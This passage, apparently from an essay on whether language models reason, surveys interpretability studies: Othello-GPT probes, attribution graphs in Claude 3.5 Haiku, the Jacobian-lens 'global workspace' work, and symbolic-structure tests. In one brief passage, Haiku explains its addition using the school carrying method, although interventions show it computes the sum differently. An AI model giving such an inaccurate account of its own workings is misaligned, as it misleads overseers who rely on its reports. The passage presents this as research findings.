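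They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20%.

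Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to label discs "black" or "white". Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Since the turn changes with every move, the direction in the activations that corresponds to "black" on one move corresponds to "white" on the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

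Both teams also edited the network's internal board by changing its activations while keeping the list of moves the same. For example, if they changed a white disc on E6 to black, and the network uses its internal board, it should predict the moves that are legal with a black disc there. The researchers counted two kinds of errors: legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and illegal moves included in them. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. With boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Copying from similar games can hardly explain this, because no game in the training data could have reached these boards. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg needed only to add a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and got 0.10 errors.

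Othello-GPT therefore meets the computational definition of reasoning in a modest way, since it works out who holds which square and uses that to determine which moves are legal. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the finding to seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

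### One model of the board or many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to have learned many separate rules for trapped discs, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it everywhere on the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, but it does not do the same for similar lines elsewhere. The neuron can be wrong about these squares, in which case later layers correct the error.

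Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activation from the board with a short decision tree, a series of questions such as "is C4 empty?". This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. They then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move to H3 legal. Averaged over all 60 squares, the probability the network gave the move fell by 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. So the neurons contribute to the predictions their rules describe, but the small effect suggests the network also has other ways to find legal moves.

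Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already found signs of this. Late in the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes its internal board. It may be using shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves by then. But changing the board in the activations still changed its predictions in late positions, so it was still using the board.

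The objection shows that Othello-GPT has not learned the rules of Othello in the compact form that people learn. But local rules can produce intermediate conclusions. An eight-layer network also has too few layers to update its board one move at a time through a 60-move game. It has to work out much of the board in parallel, and many local rules may be a reasonable way to do so.

The patchwork leaves more room for error than a single rule would. A short conventional program would never make an illegal move, but Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows over the course of a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% concerns only the top prediction.

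### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without any representation of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

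Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should accept some continuation after one sequence that it rejects after the other. They applied these tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys among 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points. Probes also suggested that the networks' activations encoded the taxi's current location.

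But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. As a result, the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

The training data seem to matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues describe experiments by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when Vafa's team replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Experts repeat good openings and avoid bad moves, so their games cover a small part of what Othello allows. A network can predict those games well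 with learned rules that fail in other games.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could infer the law of gravity from planets' orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force acting on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had organised its predictions around this law should need few examples to get the forces right. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the network failed despite training on 20 billion tokens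 and that the cause remained unclear.

The analogy in that title suggests that the experiment can't prove the network is unable to reason. Johannes Kepler could reason, and in the 17th century he predicted orbits from their elliptical shape without Newton's law of force. The network's training task didn't require knowledge of forces either. The result does still count against the idea that accurate prediction must lead a network to the underlying laws.

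In the same paper, the researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on a few labelled games. If the network treated games that led to the same board as equivalent, it should have given those games the same label. Instead, it tended to treat boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which tested how a network finds legal moves, not what it learns from a few examples of a new task. It suggests that the internal board helps the network with the task it was originally trained on but does not readily transfer to others.

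### Combining facts without writing the steps

Drawing a conclusion usually means more than tracking a board. Wang and colleagues studied it more directly in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained transformers on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them, and the networks had to give each conclusion immediately, without a chain of thought.

The networks were trained on two tasks. Composition required combining two facts, such as "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben was born in Lima", to conclude that Ana's boss was born in Lima. Comparison required using two people's ages to determine who is older. In both tasks, the networks eventually drew correct new conclusions from facts that had already been used for other conclusions in the training data, but only long after they had memorised the training examples. In a harder test, which used facts that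 had appeared in training only on their own, the networks still succeeded at comparison but failed at composition.

The researchers traced the difference to where the networks stored the facts. In the composition task, the lower layers find that Ana's boss is Ben, so the upper layers have to supply Ben's birthplace. Training stores a birthplace there only if some training example uses it as a second step. In the comparison task, the lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare them. The failure is therefore specific to networks that have different parameters in each layer and must answer in one pass. If such a network could write down "Ben" first, its lower layers could process the name and look up his birthplace.

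### Synthetic school mathematics

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch to write out step-by-step solutions to computer-generated problems. Each problem states how various quantities depend on one another and asks for one of them. The network answered 99% of new problems of the same kind correctly. After training on problems with 15 arithmetic operations, it could also solve problems with 21. It almost always computed only the quantities needed to answer the question.

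Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised the study in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He objects that the problems are gibberish, with sentences such as "The number of each Jungle Jim's International Market's Cheese equals the sum of" two similar items. All of them follow the same few templates and require no common sense. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 equals 7, and there are only 1,587 different additions, subtractions and multiplications to learn. Davis also considers the longer problems a weak test of generalisation because they differ from the training problems only in length.

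These are good reasons not to treat the study as evidence about ordinary word problems. They matter less to whether training on next tokens can produce a multi-step procedure. A network could memorise all 1,587 calculations, but it would still have to choose the right ones and put them in order. Ye and colleagues count at least 90 trillion possible solution templates for problems with 21 operations, even ignoring names and numbers.

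Davis accepts the finding about short solutions and calls it rather interesting. In one of the problems he quotes, two of the six sentences describe quantities at Riverview High that are irrelevant to the question, and the model solution never calculates them. To leave such quantities out reliably, a network has to determine what the answer depends on before it writes each line. Ye and colleagues also used probes to argue that the network works out the necessary quantities before it starts writing. Davis replies that the short solutions already imply this. The short solutions are better evidence than the probes, since a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

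The probes also suggested that the network worked out how quantities depended on each other even when the solution did not require it. Ye and colleagues presented this as a skill beyond what the training data required. Davis disagrees, because the network was learning to predict the next token rather than to solve the problem, and knowing the dependencies probably helped it predict. If he is right, training on next-token prediction in these texts encouraged the network to work out how the quantities were related.

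Davis objects more broadly that the network is not a language model, so the results may not carry over to one. His one exception is that if this network can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. The same objection and exception apply to the modular addition and Othello networks. One network that learns a procedure refutes the view that training on next tokens can only store associations, but it doesn't show that a particular large model has learned one. Large models have many more parameters and train on far more varied text, with no short list of rules behind it.

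## Interventions inside large language models

Researchers have to examine a particular large model to find out whether it has learned a procedure. They can't identify the procedure just by looking at the model's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward layers, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a large model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

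### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, get around this problem by building a more readable stand-in for part of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Its units are called features, and its training minimises

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS

Here y is the output of a feed-forward layer, ŷ is the stand-in's approximation of it, and the sum runs over the layers. S is a penalty for having many active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the penalty, the stand-in uses few features at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature may respond to mentions of Texas, and another to the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending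 in 9.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest stand-in had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. The researchers then trace how these features produce the answer to one prompt. The influence of a feature s on a later feature t is

A = a × w

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that favours the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly features and the arrows are influences. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, a program removes the least important nodes and arrows, and the researchers group similar features by hand. The program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour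 the graph explains.

The stand-in may reach an answer differently from the model it imitates, so the graph is only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Their method forces some of the effects inside the network to agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method does not force.

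Much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues also built a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model, and its top prediction matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. They can force a match on a single prompt by adding the stand-in's errors back in, but nobody can interpret those errors. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between positions, but not why. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

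Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, and they call their published examples a biased sample. They present these examples as existence proofs, which is a reasonable response to the claim that language models cannot reason, because a single counterexample would refute it. But we can't infer from these examples how often Haiku works in the ways the researchers describe.

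### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done so in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

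When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, but some required a stronger intervention.

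The Dallas case therefore supports reasoning in the computational sense, with Texas as the intermediate conclusion. The definition requires the model to chain steps together, whatever each step consists of, so the steps can be associations. Here they may well be only that, first between Dallas and Texas and then between Texas, capitals and Austin. The case is weaker evidence for reasoning in the behavioural sense, since it covers only a few prompts, and it doesn't bear on the agential sense.

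The same method also finds cases without any chain of this kind. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence. They found that the answer came mostly from the combined effect of two associations, which followed parallel paths. The words "plays" and "sport" favoured the names of sports in general, and Jordan's name favoured basketball. Suppressing either path made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other path.

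Even a model that knows both facts may fail to combine them. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the second step began only after the layers that could have carried it out. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their small transformers.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

At one stage of finding an opposite, Haiku used a relationship between representations shared by English, French and Chinese, rather than between particular words. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in each language. Of the 27 features in the main groups of shared features, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in each language.

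In another test, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. This required activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Activation that strong may put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so this result is weaker evidence about how the model normally works than one from an intervention at ordinary strength.

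### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two kinds of path at once, rather than by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as people learn to do at school. One kind estimates that the sum is near 92, from numbers near 36 and 60. The other finds only the last digit, 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

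Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path stopped working, but the estimate was mostly unaffected. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers, because suppressing the 9 instead produced 91, not the 92 expected if the model were using the remaining 6 twice.

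The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In another prompt, the model had to compute (4 + 5) × 3. Features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come, and the model used the 9 to get 27.

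These results are evidence that the model reasons in the computational sense when it adds, since it works out partial results and combines them. The model also reuses the same feature in citations, which is some evidence of reasoning in the behavioural sense, because it shows that the model can apply arithmetic in a setting that does not look like a sum.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. Its training texts contain many explanations of that method but none of the method it uses internally. The answer is therefore poor evidence of reasoning in the agential sense, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for the two paths, which comes from interventions.

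### Heuristics and trigonometry

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) describes addition in language models differently. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it found that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as a value within a certain range or a particular last digit, and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron solves the problem, but together they give the correct answer the highest score.

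Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers using some components of their activations that track a number's size and others that track its position on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. When they kept only these components, the model retained much of its ability to add. They concluded that the model adds positions on each circle, much as the small network for modular addition adds angles.

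On the circle with ten steps, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. These positions add up to 15, which is position 5 after one full turn. The circle with 100 steps would give 95 directly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The circle with two steps puts odd and even numbers 180° apart, which makes this error easy to rule out.

The two accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 responds at every tenth number, so one can describe it as either a rule about last digits or a wave that repeats every ten steps. Ameisen and colleagues see the paths they found as precise and imprecise versions of the trigonometric method, but some of their important features, such as those for numbers starting with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves. They also say that their features may not be the simplest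 way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be artefacts. The same data can therefore fit more than one account of the algorithm, even when the accounts agree that the model combines several partial results.

Many heuristics that jointly produce the right answer could count for or against the claim that a language model cannot reason. A single rule about the last digit of a sum is the kind of association the claim describes. But combining that rule with an estimate that is off by at most four always gives the right sum. If the estimate is off by six or more, the answer will have the correct last digit and the wrong tens. So the combination is a procedure whose successes and failures one can predict from its parts, and it applies to sums that the model has never seen.

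Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs intermediate steps here. Suppose a single unit adds up signals from the two numbers and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. It could not recognise every pair that sums to 5 without also responding to other pairs, because

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

where f is the unit's total input above the threshold. Both sides contain the same signals in a different order. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The unit then also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. Features for particular pairs of digits solve this problem, and later features combine them.

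The heuristics count against the stronger claim that the model has learned the general method of addition taught at school. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but rules fitted to two-digit numbers may fail on ten-digit ones. Like the local rules in Othello-GPT, heuristics can meet the computational definition of reasoning and still be too narrow to meet the behavioural one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

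Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

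When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at this point, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The same intervention had no effect at the other positions where the researchers tried it, which suggests that these features did not simply make the model more likely to write "rabbit" at any point. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line, including "like", which set up the comparison. The model was using a representation of the line's last word to choose the words that led up to it.

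This supports part of the computational sense, because the model internally represents something it has not yet written and uses it to produce what comes next. But a rhyme is a goal, not a conclusion drawn from premises, so the case is better evidence of planning than of inference. It still shows a large model preparing for a token several words ahead, which its pretraining encourages. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed them in the rest, or the model may sometimes write without planning the rhyme.

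### Propositional logic

Sums and state capitals involve specialised knowledge, whereas propositional logic concerns words such as "and", "or" and "not", which apply to any subject. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models on problems like this one: A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B". The model had to say whether C is true without writing out any steps. C is true because B is false. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, and about half required the model to work out one truth value before another.

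Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, answered about 87% of the problems correctly when the facts came before the logical expression. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got 64% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the facts came after the expression, the Qwen3 models fell to about 74%, even though the order makes no logical difference.

The researchers then looked inside the models using two kinds of intervention. In the first, they replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, which removes the specific information in them. This did the most damage in the early layers for the facts, the middle layers for the logical expression, and the late layers for the final question. The order was the same in all four models, and it didn't change when the facts came after the expression. The stages overlapped, and in a few early layers all three parts mattered.

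For the second intervention, they paired each problem with one in which a changed fact reversed the answer. In the example, making B true makes C false. They copied an activation from the original problem into the changed one and measured how far this moved the model back towards the original answer:

D = [P(correct) − P(wrong)] after the copy − [P(correct) − P(wrong)] before it

The "correct" answer is the answer to the original problem. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and the wrong answer 0.9 on the changed problem, and copying the activation swaps these probabilities, then D is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. The largest effects came from a few tokens at the ends of sections, such as the truth value that ends a statement of fact. In the middle layers, the effect moved from this truth value to the place where the expression mentions the letter it belongs to. The researchers take this to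 mean that attention looks up the value of B and copies it to where B appears in the expression.

This is evidence that the models' answers depend on the truth values in the prompt, and that the models process the parts of the problem in a consistent order. It gives less information about how a model applies "or" once it has looked up the values. An earlier study by Hong and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, went further on a narrower task, one-step problems with "if … then". It identified attention components that find the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer.

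Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems in which a model answered both versions correctly. This left about three-quarters of the pairs for the Qwen3 models with the facts first, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of the Llama and Mistral answers in the analysis may have been lucky guesses. The researchers limit their conclusion to successful reasoning and don't claim to explain how the models fail.

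### Swapping an unspoken intermediate conclusion

The Dallas experiment changed an intermediate conclusion in a hand-picked example. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did something similar with larger sets of prompts in newer Claude models. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they compute

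J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The fraction measures how much a slight change in the activation at an earlier layer changes the activation after the last layer. The average runs over many positions in a thousand texts. Combining J with the model's output step gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. If an activation points strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is in a position to mention spiders, even if it never does.

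To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Using the lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. An activation with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would now have one of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

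They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates weaken the objection that interpretability research relies on selected examples, though the test still covers only questions with a known intermediate step.

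The spider result has a rival explanation. The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the researchers would have inserted the answer itself. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The researchers found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

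A further test used 90 two-step questions. The researchers found a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part that lies along the lens's directions and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the first part in later layers.

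Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of representations to a "global workspace". In the neuroscientific theory of that name, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. To test whether the representations were similarly available, they swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked different things about it. Replacing France with China, for instance, changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps produced the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

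The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to write. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification was almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

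The study provides stronger evidence of reasoning in the computational sense than the Dallas case does, because it measures how often an intervention on an intermediate conclusion redirects the answer. The comparison with consciousness concerns a different question, whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it, and *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, concludes that the findings don't settle it. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper changed during its preparation, partly in response to their questions.

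### Patterns that look like reasoning

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that reading a word from a model's activations is not enough to tell which outputs it affects. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the lens detected "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model named French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

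*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports other misleading patterns in latent reasoning models. These models feed some of their own activations back in as their next input instead of writing a chain of thought in words. Earlier researchers had examined these "latent thoughts" in a model called Coconut as it searched for a path through a network of connected points. The thoughts seemed to represent several possible paths at once and gradually narrow to the right one.

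Aswal and colleagues trained a comparison model that received fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back activations. It showed the same pattern, so feeding activations back could not be the cause. Removing the latent thoughts from Coconut lowered its accuracy on the path problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Because a network may switch to a backup method when researchers remove something, they also inserted the thoughts from an intact run into a run on a different problem. This did nothing to restore the original answer.

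On arithmetic problems, by contrast, removing the latent thoughts reduced Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the model did depend on them. But removing them from a variant trained on the same material in a less regular order raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. Neither the presence of latent thoughts nor readable patterns in them are enough to tell whether they help.

The main experiments used specially trained versions of GPT-2, so the numbers don't apply to Claude. The criticism applies most directly to studies that only read activations, and less to the Dallas and spider experiments, in which changing the intermediate concept changed the answer in a specific way. But Aswal and colleagues add that even a successful intervention can fit several explanations, as the two accounts of addition illustrate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite recent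 calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

One way to do this is to require predictions about problems that the researchers have not examined. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) complain that compelling case studies still dominate the field and are hard to generalise. They propose a competition in which participants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem, then predict whether it will also solve altered versions, without seeing its answers to them. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe of its activations predicted correctly in up to 58% of cases, and a method based on the model's confidence while writing its chain of thought reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both methods are simple baselines, and neither traces a circuit.

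## Whether a model's vectors contain symbolic structure

An older objection to neural networks, which applies to reasoning in general, is that reasoning depends on how the parts of a thought fit together, and association does not capture this. Fodor and Pylyshyn directed this objection at connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with neural networks, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

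They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for A, and exciting the first excites the second. The other machine, which they call classical, writes symbols on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. This rule works for any two sentences, so the machine can also infer "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The rule works because "A" is literally a part of "A and B" on the tape. The connectionist machine's node for "A and B" has no such parts. Only its label does, and the machine would run the same way with any other label. It would also need more nodes and connections for each new inference.

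Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate the same point about understanding with the sentence "dogs chase cats". Anyone who understands it can also understand "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They argued that symbolic systems have it by construction, while the neural networks of their time did not.

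A network could distinguish such sentences with features like "John-subject" and "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Separating them would take more specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", and the network would need about as many of these as there are sentences in English.

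They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the result as a dilemma for connectionism. Either networks merely associate unstructured representations, which explains little of cognition, or they process structured ones and only show how a symbolic mind is implemented. The second option is a problem for the view that networks can replace symbolic theories of the mind, but not for the view that networks can reason, because a network that implements a symbolic system also carries out that system's inferences. For language models, the important question is therefore whether their representations have structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that many connectionists were trying to build structured representations into networks.

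### Binding words to roles

Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (1, 1) plus the vector for "chase". The sum records which animals are involved but not which one does the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position.

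In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product representations. Each role in the sentence also gets a vector, say (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a matrix. Adding the matrices for both words gives, with a bar between the first row and the second:

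cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0 | 0 0] + [0 0 | 0 1] = [1 0 | 0 1]

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [0 0 | 1 0] + [0 1 | 0 0] = [0 1 | 1 0]

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can recover the words from them. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject vector gives (1, 0), which is "cats", and multiplying the second matrix by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is "dogs".

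With these simple numbers, each pair of word and role has its own cell, so the matrix looks like a list of features such as "cats-subject". The difference becomes clear when the vectors are longer and have few zeros. The same vector for "cats" is then used in every role, and the same vector for "subject" is used with every word. A network with a vector for each of 80 nouns and six roles can represent all 480 pairs without storing anything for a particular pair. Roles such as "object of the second clause" also let it distinguish who loves whom from who hates whom.

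*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists a longer, 1990 version of Smolensky's proposal among several models offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and adds that it was generally unclear whether these models met the challenge. Such proposals also did not show that an ordinary network would learn this kind of structure by itself.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky is also one of the researchers who recently tested this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a method called DISCOVER, which tries to replace the vectors a network computes with the output of an equation:

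E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for the i-th word or letter, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and E is the resulting representation of the whole input. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the combined f and r vectors to fit the format of the network's own vectors. The researchers choose the roles, and a training program then adjusts f, r, W and b until E is as close as possible to the network's vectors. The researchers then feed E into the rest of the network in place of its own vector and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

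They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One part of each network encodes the list as a single vector, and another writes the reversed list from that vector. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the equation could replace the first part. In all ten networks of this kind, at least 99.98% of the answers were still correct.

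The equation cannot fit every set of vectors. Counting positions only from the left is a sensible way to encode a list, but it gave poor results for these networks, as did giving all letters the same role. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the successful scheme with 21, so the fit did not come simply from having more numbers to adjust. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network, including transformers, and three tasks that depend on the order of the letters, and average accuracy was at least 97.3% in every combination. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, giving all letters the same role worked fairly well. The networks seem to learn this structure mainly when their task requires it.

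### Sentences in seven large models

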